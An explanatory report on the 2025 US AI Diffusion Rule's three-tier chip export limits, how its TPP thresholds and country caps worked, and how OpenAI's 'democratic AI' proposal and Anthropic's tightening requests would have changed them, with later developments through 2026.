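# OpenAI and Anthropic on the AI Diffusion Rule's Country Tiers, March 2025

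## What was the AI Diffusion Rule, and how did its three tiers work?

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation that limited how many advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips most countries could buy. The Biden administration published it on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. It sorted countries into three groups, which commentators came to call tiers: 18 close allies that could buy almost freely, a large middle group under numerical limits, and arms-embargoed states such as China that could buy almost nothing. In March 2025, two American AI companies asked the new Trump administration to change the rule. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wanted to open the top tier to countries that committed to "democratic AI", while Anthropic, the maker of Claude, wanted tighter limits. In May 2025, before exporters had to comply,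 the Commerce Department told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and said a formal repeal would follow, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a particular product to a particular buyer abroad. Most American goods don't need one. Those that do are mainly goods with both military and civilian uses. For these goods, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, lists the controlled products, decides on licence applications and enforces the controls. BIS reviews some applications under a "presumption of approval", which means it grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to, and others under a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses by default. BIS also writes licence exceptions, which let a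 seller ship without applying if the sale meets set conditions.

Before 2018, US policy let chip firms sell China a range of products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. In October 2022, BIS restricted sales of advanced chips to China, arguing that military and intelligence services there would use AI for weapons design, battlefield decisions and mass surveillance. A year later, it extended the restriction to more countries. The Diffusion Rule dealt with large numbers of chips reaching any buyer, whereas the earlier measures dealt with even small numbers reaching hostile buyers.

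### Measuring a chip

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula in the rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The 2 reflects the industry's habit of counting each such step as two operations. The H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022 and the usual yardstick in this debate, performs roughly 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 1,980 times 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The controls covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and also lesser chips, down to 1,600, that packed enough performance into each square millimetre.

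TPP measures only arithmetic performance, so it does not reflect a strength of the H20, a weaker relative of the H100 that Nvidia designed to stay under the thresholds for China. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, rates the H200 at almost six times the power of the H20. But inference, or running a trained model, usually depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. The H20 is 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*.

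At 15,800 TPP per chip, the rule's main limits convert as follows.

| Limit | TPP | H100s (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| No-licence threshold, per buyer per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap at its highest, with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated operator, per country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
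| The same, last quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

### Who could buy what

BIS required a licence to send controlled chips to any country, but made exceptions. The broadest was for Tier 1: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Norway and ten members of the European Union (Belgium, the Netherlands, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). BIS said it chose countries whose governments had measures against diversion, the passing on of chips to barred countries, and whose firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared security interests of the US and its allies. A Tier 1 buyer needed no licence, but it had to certify that it would not resell the chips outside the group or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. The exception depended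 on where a company was headquartered as well as where the chips were going, so a data centre in Germany with an Indian parent company did not qualify.

Tier 3 covered Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its existing policy for them, a presumption of denial for any quantity. The policy also applied to subsidiaries, wherever located, of companies headquartered in these countries.

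All other countries, about 120 by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, fell into Tier 2. A buyer there could take up to 26,900,000 TPP without a licence. The rule's text sets this limit per buyer per calendar year, across all sellers, and the Census Bureau told exporters the same in its notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*. Press and policy discussion often mistook it for a limit on the size of an order. The rule counted the ultimate parent company as the buyer, so a firm could not multiply its allowance through subsidiaries. This did not cover unrelated front companies, a problem Anthropic would raise. Sales through distributors did not qualify for the allowance.

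Above that threshold a Tier 2 buyer needed a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume approval until the country reached its cap of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027, and refuse after that. The cap was the same for every country in the tier, whatever its size, so India and Iceland each had a cap of about 50,000 H100s. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count towards the cap. Nor did purchases under the no-licence threshold, according to BIS's press release of 13 January 2025, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*.

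There were two ways past the cap. One was an arrangement between governments, under which a country that gave the US government suitable assurances about protecting the chips could have its cap raised by up to 100 per cent. The regulation included a place to list such countries, but BIS had listed none when it published the rule.

The other way was for a data-centre company to become a "validated end user", an operator that BIS had vetted in advance. Companies with headquarters in the US or Tier 1 could apply for universal status, a single approval to build anywhere outside Tier 3. In exchange, they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled computing power in the US and Tier 1, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the US. These requirements mattered most to the big cloud providers because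 they tied growth in Tier 2 to growth at home.

A Tier 2 company could apply only for national status, and had to apply separately for each country. Each approval had a ceiling, separate from the country cap, that rose from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. BIS set the ceilings to trail the clusters needed for the most advanced models by about twelve months, or one generation. The text is not quite consistent about whether approval required an agreement between governments. In one passage, government assurances "may be sought" before an approval, but the detailed guidelines make a government-to-government arrangement a condition of eligibility for Tier 2 firms and allow BIS to withdraw the approval if either government ends the arrangement.

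Both kinds of operator had to meet the security standard that US agencies apply to cloud services holding their most sensitive unclassified data. They also had to vet staff with unescorted access, remove advanced Chinese chips and networking gear from their supply chains, and report their chip holdings every six months. The rule also barred windows in the server core and required either roving guards around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

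### Model weights

The rule also covered models themselves. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards. For the first time, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to export the weights of closed models, meaning those whose weights are not published, if they were trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations. BIS would presume denial for recipients headquartered outside the US and Tier 1 countries. It justified this strictness on the grounds that a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere in an instant, so a single leak is enough to lose control of them.

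Several exceptions narrowed the control. American and Tier 1 companies could store their weights in any country outside Tier 3 if the facility met the security conditions. The rule exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models weaker than the best open one, so the effective threshold would rise as open models improved. It added no restrictions on access through an application programming interface, which lets customers use a model without holding its weights. But BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US controls.

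A rough calculation relates this threshold to the chip limits. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. Assuming it sustains 40 per cent of that, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. That is nearly five years for a buyer with 1,700 H100s, or about two months for a country's whole allotment of 50,000 in one cluster. So the country cap alone did not put a model of that size out of reach. It would have constrained frontier training only to the extent that several buyers shared the allotment or, as BIS expected, frontier models came to need more computation.

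### One buyer, three orders

If BIS had applied the rule as written, a cloud company headquartered in Brazil, a Tier 2 country, could have ordered 1,000 H100s in the second half of 2025 without a licence, because the order's 15.8 million TPP is under the yearly allowance. The company would have had to buy directly from an exporter and sign a statement that it had not used up its allowance, and the exporter would have had to notify BIS. The company could then have ordered about 700 more H100s without a licence before January.

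Its next order, later that year, is for 10,000 H100s. At 158 million TPP, the order needs a licence, and the application must include a purchase order or an equivalent contract. BIS presumes approval, provided that Brazil has room under its cap, and the licence generally lasts one year. The order uses a fifth of Brazil's cap through the end of 2027. If other Brazilian buyers have already claimed 45,000 H100s, the order will not fit under the cap, however good the company's security is.

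In early 2026 the company wants 100,000 more chips, twice the country cap. Even doubling the cap would not leave enough room, because the 10,000 chips already licensed count against it. The company therefore has to become a national validated operator, which requires the security work described above and an arrangement between the Brazilian and US governments. Such an operator can have up to about 120,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2026, enough for this order and the 11,000 chips the company already has. If it can't get that status, it could rent capacity from an American cloud provider with universal status, which could place up to 7 per cent of its computing power in Brazil.

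### Reasons and complaints

BIS's most concrete reason for the rule was diversion. It pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries, and argued that only a worldwide licence requirement would let it track where chips went.

The rule's broader aim was to control where the most advanced AI is built. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security release that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the US and closely allied countries. BIS added that spreading the technology in stages would give governments time to understand each generation of models before the weights and the largest clusters moved abroad. Because this aim went well beyond preventing smuggling, the cap would have applied even to honest Tier 2 buyers, and much of the criticism began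 with that point.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that the administration should keep the rule's security standards for data centres but drop its quantity limits. He argued that the limits would make customers in Tier 2 countries such as Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel doubt whether American suppliers could serve them, which would benefit China.

Google complained in March 2025 that the rule put disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers. The complaint had some substance, because a universal operator had to keep its whole fleet within the required percentages and give BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a data centre in a new location.

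The chip industry objected to the whole design. In its comments to BIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the approach "poorly calibrated" and "uninformed by accurate data" (SIA, 2025). It rejected the assurance that the rule would leave the vast majority of AI technology alone, and described the rule as a worldwide quota system on mainstream computing products, regardless of use. That description is fair for data-centre chips, but slightly overstated for others, because BIS extended an existing exception so that chips not meant for data centres could go to nearly all countries outside Tier 3 without a licence.

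Officials in Brussels objected that the rule divided the European Union. Only ten of its 27 members were in Tier 1, although all 27 share a single market. Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the European commissioners for technology and trade, responded on the day of the announcement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk. BIS had published its two criteria but had not explained how it applied them to each country, so a government left out of Tier 1 could not tell which one it had failed.

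Critics and supporters could send their views to two places. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) took comments on the rule itself from 15 January to 15 May 2025, the day exporters had to start complying, and received 67. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) held a general request for ideas for President Trump's AI Action Plan from 6 February to 15 March 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic made their March proposals on the tiers in response to OSTP's request.

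## What did OpenAI propose, and how would "democratic AI" have decided a country's tier?

OpenAI sent its answer to OSTP on 13 March 2025. The submission covers five subjects, including copyright and state AI laws, and its second part deals with export controls. In that part, Lehane (2025), who signed as OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, argued that keeping AI technology from China was too narrow a goal and that the US should also be "winning diffusion", meaning getting as much of the world as possible to adopt democratic values and build on democratic infrastructure.

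Lehane borrowed two terms from sales planning. A company's total addressable market is everyone who could conceivably buy its product, and its serviceable addressable market is the part it can realistically reach. For Lehane, the total market was the whole world except China and its few allies, and the serviceable market was the countries that would prefer to build AI "on democratic rails". He wanted Washington to persuade as many of those countries as possible to commit. He gave no figures for either market and did not list the countries in them. OpenAI started from how many countries the US could win as customers, while BIS had started from how much computing power a country could safely hold.

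### The redrawn tiers

OpenAI kept the three tiers and moved most of the world up into the first.

| | Who belongs | What they may buy | What security they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Tier 1 | American allies, and other countries that commit to democratic AI and pose a relatively low risk of diversion | Advanced chips, with no country cap | No ties to Tier 3 military or intelligence services; no Chinese equipment such as Huawei chips; corporate control by Tier 1 companies; safeguards for networks, model weights and staff |
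| OpenAI's Tier 2 | Only countries with a history of failing to prevent diversion | Advanced chips, for buyers that meet the security terms | The Tier 1 terms, plus further corporate governance controls and technical protection against diversion |
| OpenAI's Tier 3 | China and other countries under a US arms embargo | No advanced chips | None, since they may not buy |

Most of the security terms are suggestions, because Lehane wrote that requirements "could include" them. He also did not specify some basic rules, such as whether a Tier 1 buyer would need a licence.

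Lehane proposed ending the caps as part of his plan for Tier 1, which most of the capped countries would have joined. For the countries left in Tier 2, he proposed further measures "in addition to the steps above", which include ending the caps. Read literally, his proposal would have left no country with a cap. Controls on Tier 2 would then have depended on who the buyer was and how well it guarded its chips, with no national limit.

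Lehane mentioned Huawei, the Chinese company whose Ascend chips compete with Nvidia's, in two places. He wanted the US to coordinate "global bans" on Chinese-aligned AI infrastructure, and he listed a ban on Chinese equipment among the security terms for data centres. A global ban would apply to every data centre in a participating country, including those that had never bought an American chip, while the January rule bound only validated operators.

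A Tier 2 country could move up by adopting the democratic principles and managing diversion better. The US would help the country's government strengthen security and would set up a transparent process to judge whether the country was ready to move up. Lehane also wanted public money and private companies to speed the development of hardware-enabled mechanisms, features built into a chip that could, for example, report its location. In the meantime, a well-secured buyer in a Tier 2 country could still import advanced chips.

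For Tier 3, Lehane proposed keeping the existing controls and perhaps extending them to chips needed for large-scale inference and reinforcement learning, and to components for making AI chips and data centres. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and training rewards the better ones, so much of the computation is inference. The H20 chip, which was then legal to sell to China, is strong at inference. Lehane did not name it, but the control he proposed would probably have covered it.

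### The three principles

Lehane took the principles from OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, a policy paper that AGORA's *AI in America*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates to 13 January 2025, the day BIS announced the rule. They are:

1. a free market, with fair competition that drives innovation;
2. freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, in exchange for following technical safety standards and answering for breaches;
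3. preventing governments from using AI to amass power and control their citizens, or to threaten or coerce other states.

Two of the three principles concern markets and users, and the third concerns governments. None covers elections, courts or the press, so a state could in theory satisfy all three without being a democracy. The principle about governments is the hardest to check because they rarely publish how their security services use AI, while outsiders can see whether a country lets foreign companies sell AI there.

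It is not entirely clear whose principles would have counted. In the part on export controls, Lehane wrote of principles "set out by the US government", which suggests that OpenAI's three were a draft for a list that the government would write and could later change. It is also unclear what would have qualified as a commitment. Countries were to commit "by deploying AI systems in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens", which sounds like a test of conduct, but a country that had deployed little AI could only have promised to deploy it that way.

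### Four countries

Lehane gave two different definitions of the first tier. Under the shorter one, a country qualifies by committing to the principles. Under the longer one, which the table follows, a country qualifies if it is an American ally, or if it makes that commitment and poses a low risk of diversion. The longer definition is more careful, so it is the better one to test.

Poland, a member of NATO and the European Union, would clearly move from Tier 2 to Tier 1 under OpenAI's scheme and lose its cap. But it would qualify as an ally, without any assessment of its commitment to democratic AI. On the same reading, Turkey, also a NATO member, would qualify however its government used AI.

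Singapore could plausibly commit to the principles and still have a diversion problem. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that officials said might contain Nvidia chips. A "history of failing" to prevent diversion would put Singapore in Tier 2, but a prosecution can also be evidence that a government enforces its laws. Lehane did not say how many incidents count as a history, or how old they may be. His wording also covers chips "used by" Tier 3 countries, which could include rented ones. Fortune (2025) described a grey market of small data-centre companies in Asia and the Middle East that ask few questions about who is renting their servers. If governments were held responsible for every such company, Tier 2 might be much larger than OpenAI intended.

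India is a democracy and a US partner but not a treaty ally. Suppose the US government found India's record on diversion acceptable, but India declined to sign a US-written list of principles. Without an alliance or a commitment, India could not enter Tier 1. It would not belong in Tier 2 either, because Lehane limited that tier to countries with a history of failure, and it is under no arms embargo, so it would have no tier. This gap is serious because undecided countries are the ones a policy of "winning diffusion" most needs to persuade.

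The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is doubtful on both criteria, because it is a federation of hereditary monarchies and its ties to Chinese technology worried American officials. A risk of diversion would keep it out of Tier 1, but only past failures to prevent diversion would put it in Tier 2. If officials were worried but found no such failures, the UAE, like India, would have no tier. None of the principles requires elections, so it could later have moved up to Tier 1 without changing its form of government.

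Lehane did not say who would judge a country's commitment. BIS would presumably have done it, though its expertise is in shipments and buyers, not in how governments treat their citizens. He also proposed no penalty for breaking a commitment and no procedure for moving a country down from Tier 1. Elsewhere in the submission, he suggested a "Compact for AI", under which allies and partners would agree on common standards for protecting data centres. The compact could have grown into an institution with members and rules, but he did not connect it to the tiers.

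### Arguments for and against

OpenAI mainly argued that countries unable to buy enough American technology would turn to China. Lehane predicted that Beijing would spread its AI through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure finance abroad, as he said it had done with Huawei. The Semiconductor Industry Association made a similar argument, warning in comments quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025) that a burdensome framework would only make rival AI products more attractive.

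This argument's strength depends on how many good chips China can supply, and Lehane gave no figures for Chinese output or for orders American companies had lost. His proposed ban on Huawei chips also complicates the argument, because a country that had given up Huawei chips could hardly threaten to buy them. The two requests make most sense as a bargain in which a country gives up Chinese chips and gets American ones without a cap.

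A second argument, about fairness, was that the rule capped traditional allies such as Poland and Israel (Fortune, 2025). That ranking is hard to defend if the tiers measure friendship. But BIS also wanted to keep the training of frontier models in the US and a few allied countries, and a friendly country can undermine that aim by building many data centers. Senators Warren and Rounds (2025) raised this concern in July, when they asked the administration to keep provisions that encourage companies to hold most of their computing power at home. Lehane's proposals would have removed the caps without adding another way to keep training in those countries.

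A government that wants 100,000 chips has a strong incentive to sign a pledge about freedom, but signing gives it little reason to change how it governs. The other half of OpenAI's test, excluding Chinese equipment and keeping data centres under Tier 1 ownership, would be hard for some countries to meet, but it screens for alignment with the US and good security. Passing it is weak evidence of how a government treats its citizens, which was the basis for calling the scheme "democratic".

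OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome, and it was open about wanting larger markets for American AI. Its summary of the proposals, OpenAI (2025), called for "a commercial growth lens", and Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that global expansion would be one key to making the company's huge investments pay off. This interest may have shaped the test, since open markets and freedom for users also make it easier to sell ChatGPT, but it does not make OpenAI's argument false.

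### OpenAI's own partners

On 7 May 2025 the company began to choose partner countries itself through a programme called OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI (2025) offered governments help building data centres, a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and a fund for local start-ups. In return, partners would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. The programme's first phase was to be ten projects. The announcement repeated a shorter version of the democratic principles, without the clause about threatening or coercing other states.

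It did not explain how OpenAI would decide whether a country met them. In a paper on security ten days later, OpenAI promised to protect its models, control which staff could access them, review the risks before each deployment and work with export control officials. These are OpenAI's own duties, and the paper contains no test of whether a partner is democratic.

The first partner was the UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, also from May 2025, announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with 200 megawatts due in 2026, and described the programme behind it as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". Lehane promoted the project as AI on "democratic rails", in the words of Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*. The Emirati company G42 leads the wider campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's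 national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In exchange for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites.

Those terms concern China and investment, and no commitment in OpenAI's announcement restricts how the Emirati government may use AI on its own citizens. So in practice, a country could count as a partner in democratic AI by siding with the US. *Open weights and AI for all* also suggests this when it describes offering OpenAI's open models to governments as a way to build AI "on US-led rails".

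The project would also have exceeded the caps. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, so 200 megawatts would run about 140,000 of them and a full gigawatt about 700,000. Both numbers are far above the country cap of 50,000, and the full cluster would have exceeded even the ceiling for a national validated operator. Other OpenAI plans would have met the same limits. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Oracle Helping Handle Chip Export Controls* (2025) listed the UAE, Argentina and Norway among the countries where OpenAI had explored data centres, and of these only Norway had been in the original Tier 1.

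OpenAI's best defence is that it put the safeguards in its models. Its page on adapting ChatGPT for different countries says that its red-line principles, which put human safety and human rights first, apply to every deployment, including those for partner governments. This constraint does not depend on trusting the partner, but it covers only what OpenAI's own models do. A government with a large cluster of chips could run other models on it, so a test for exporting chips would have to cover the government too.

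So far the known government uses in Abu Dhabi are mundane. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that OpenAI signed four agreements there in November 2026. Under one of them, its models help officials check applications for permits and certificates, beginning with food imports. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. None of this breaches the principle about governments. It is less clear whether OpenAI would object if a later use did, especially as it may come to depend on the region for money. Lee (2026) wrote in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

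### Later statements

OpenAI does not appear to have filed a comment with BIS on the rule. None has surfaced, though the docket entry in the Federal Register (2025) gives only the number of comments, not the commenters' names. Anthropic published the comment it sent in April.

OpenAI wrote to OSTP again on 27 October 2025, when the rule had gone unenforced for five months. Lehane (2025) wrote mainly about electricity and asked for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year. He did not mention country tiers or caps. On export controls, he asked only that BIS and its counterpart for military goods let companies do safety testing in sensitive fields, such as biological and nuclear risks, without lengthy licensing.

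Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had meanwhile expressed doubts about chip controls in general. In remarks to CNBC quoted by Windows Central, he said a government might control the wrong thing, or people might build their own chip factories or find other ways around the controls. His doubts are in some tension with the March proposal to extend the controls on China, although he did not call for lifting them.

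OpenAI's message on China became less clear in 2026. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) reported that the federal framework OpenAI proposed in June had a single line asking the government to "strengthen export controls" and did not name China. *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July Altman was again describing the AI race as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states. In October, congressional aides and lobbyists told Politico that the company had stopped pressing for strict limits on sales to China. Nvidia, which opposes such limits, had completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February. One lobbyist gave a different reason, saying that nobody wanted to challenge the president.

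By 13 November 2026, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI supported an effort in Congress to restrict China's access to AI chips, according to *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026). That effort concerns the countries OpenAI had placed in Tier 3. The company does not seem to have publicly returned to its plan for the other two tiers.

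## What did Anthropic propose, and where did the two companies disagree?

Anthropic answered OSTP on 6 March 2025, a week before OpenAI did. On 29 April, about two weeks before exporters had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, it also sent BIS a comment on the rule. The March document covers AI policy in general, including energy and government use of AI, and has about a page on export controls. The April document is a long defence of the rule. It repeats some of the March requests almost word for word, adds new ones, and explains the reasons in detail.

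### The March submission

Anthropic's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) contains four specific requests on chips, including one to control the H20. Anthropic conceded that the H20 is worse than the H100 for initial training, but said it excels at generating text and so suits reinforcement learning.

Anthropic also wanted government-to-government agreements with countries at high risk of smuggling. Before such a country could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from US companies, it would have to align its export controls with those of the US, act against smuggling to China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. This threshold matches the rule's country cap if the chips are H100s, but the rule measured computing power instead of counting chips, so 50,000 newer, faster chips would have exceeded the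 cap. Anthropic did not say which countries it considered high-risk.

Anthropic's other two requests were to lower the no-licence threshold, which it valued at about $40 million an order, and to give BIS more money for enforcement. It proposed no figure for either, and left the End-User Review Committee, the interagency body that vets foreign buyers, to set the new threshold.

Anthropic also supported export restrictions on "certain model weights", without saying which. It worried that a rival that stole a single frontier model would gain a system trained on chips the rival could not buy.

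### The April comment

By late April the administration had restricted the H20, so Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) praised that step and kept the other requests. Anthropic now wanted the agreements to cover remote access as well, in which a Chinese company rents chips abroad instead of buying them. It also suggested that Tier 2 countries with strong data-centre security and technology controls should be able to "move tiers" and obtain more chips. It did not say whether a country that moved up would lose its cap or only get a higher one. Anthropic was therefore asking to loosen the rule for some countries as well as tighten it.

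Anthropic's most urgent request was that the government not pause the rule while revising it. It warned that a delay would invite hoarding, noting that Chinese firms had ordered 1.3 million H20 chips, worth $16 billion, before the restriction, after receiving about a million in all of 2024. This is good evidence that Chinese buyers rush to order when they expect a ban. It is less directly relevant to the Diffusion Rule, because those were legal orders from China and the rule's caps would have applied to buyers in Tier 2 countries.

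### Would older chips cost ten times as much?

Anthropic argued that the controls would freeze China at today's technology threshold while American chips kept improving. It said countries using older, permitted chips could face training costs ten times as high by 2027. The figure comes from a 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Anthropic linked the figure to computing power doubling every two years in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), posted the day after the comment.

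At that rate, the two years from 2025 to 2027 give a factor of two. A factor of ten takes about 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years, so the comparison has to start around 2020. That starting point makes sense because Nvidia released the A100 that year. The chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,000, just above the control threshold of 4,800. A buyer limited to permitted data-centre chips is therefore stuck slightly below the 2020 level, and seven years at that rate gives a factor of about 11. The tenfold figure therefore holds if chip prices stay roughly level.

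However, it assumes that China has nothing better than the American chips that export rules permit, and a table in the Anthropic comment shows otherwise. Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers half as many operations per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and about a third as many per chip, which is a real handicap but far less than a tenfold one.

China's shortage of chips is a stronger point than the age of the chips it has. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes Chinese hardware as closing the gap on paper but held back by manufacturing costs and unreliable software. Anthropic quoted Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who called the embargo on high-end chips his main constraint.

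Anthropic also cited Epoch AI data showing that since late 2021 American labs have increased their training compute fivefold a year and Chinese labs threefold. The Chinese slowdown began almost a year before the October 2022 chip controls, so the controls cannot have started it, though they may have prolonged it.

The larger problem is that this argument supports controls on China, and those controls existed before the Diffusion Rule. It supports limits on Poland or Brazil only if chips sold there end up in China.

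### Would data centres move abroad?

Anthropic's second argument concerns the caps directly. It noted that the US share of world chip production had fallen from 40 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent, and that Chinese firms now dominate solar panels and lithium-ion batteries. It said both industries began in the US, though Japan's Sony was the first to sell lithium-ion batteries, in 1991. Anthropic predicted that subsidies and cheap energy would draw AI data centres abroad in the same way if there were no controls. Within three to five years, it said, the US could depend on foreign data centres to run its models and perhaps to train them.

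The comparison with solar panels is loose, because Chinese competitors took over that industry, whereas an American cloud company that builds in Malaysia still owns the data centre and buys American chips. The company does lose protection from the host government, which could cut off the power or seize the equipment. That risk matters most for frontier training and much less for a data centre used to answer customers' questions.

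Country caps were also probably not the right tool. The rule already required American operators with universal status to keep at least half of their controlled computing power in the United States, which would have served Anthropic's purpose without capping anyone else.

In March, Anthropic had also given a different reason developers might leave, which was a lack of electricity. It expected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, and asked for 50 gigawatts of new capacity for the AI industry by then. If power is the bottleneck, a cap can stop a company from building abroad, but it can't supply the electricity the company needs to run its chips at home.

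### Ten orders of 1,699 chips

The third argument was that smuggling happens on a large scale, and Anthropic singled out the no-licence threshold. Its post warned that people can make "multiple purchases just under this limit". Ten orders just under 1,700 H100s would total about 17,000 chips, worth $400 million. None of these orders would count against the country cap. A cluster of that size could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under six months, on the same assumptions as the earlier estimate.

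One buyer could not place a second order of 1,699 chips in the same year without a licence, because the allowance is yearly and covers a whole corporate group. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), the section of the regulation that sets the threshold, allows any number of shipments within the yearly total. At best, a company could order once in December and again in January, for about 3,400 chips. To get 17,000 in one year, a smuggler would need ten companies with no visible common owner.

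BIS would also have known about the ten orders, even though they didn't need its approval. The seller had to send it each buyer's signed certification within 30 days of export, and to notify it before a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. To catch the smuggler, someone at BIS would have had to notice that the ten companies shared an address or a director. This makes Anthropic's request for enforcement money more persuasive than its request for a lower threshold. Halving the threshold would force a smuggler to set up twenty companies instead of ten, and would make every honest buyer of 1,000 chips apply for a license.

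### Tall tales and real smuggling

Anthropic cited cases of chip smuggling in which people hid processors in a fake pregnancy bump and packed graphics chips with live lobsters. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that within days an Nvidia spokesperson ridiculed the idea that "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" are smuggled that way, and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic answered that shell companies and smuggling were a well-documented problem.

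Nvidia's criticism of the examples had some merit. According to a footnote in the Anthropic comment, the fake baby bump held more than 200 Intel Alder Lake processors, which are made for ordinary PCs. Another of the comment's cases, in which 53,000 banned chips were sent to China through a South Korean company, involved only $12 million, or about $230 a chip, whereas Anthropic itself values an H100 at over $23,000. The $390 million Singapore fraud case was much more relevant.

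Later evidence supports the general claim far better than those anecdotes did. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data were patchy. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the fullest estimate so far. It counts alleged diversions outside China and, separately, sales by grey-market dealers inside it, then adjusts for undetected cases and false reports. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. The estimate relies partly on CNAS's work, since the calculation for dealers borrows from an earlier CNAS model.

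Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although mismatched trade records can have other causes.

In Epoch AI's list of alleged chip diversions, cases small enough to fit under the no-licence threshold make up less than 1 per cent of the computing power. Two larger cases account for almost 90 per cent. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose Malaysian data centres reportedly hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. Small deals are harder to detect, so their true share is probably higher, but the list is still weak support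 for making the threshold a priority.

The Megaspeed case better supports the rule's worldwide licence requirement. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, far more than the threshold, so under the rule it would have had to apply to BIS for a licence for most of its later purchases. BIS might not have detected deception in an application, however.

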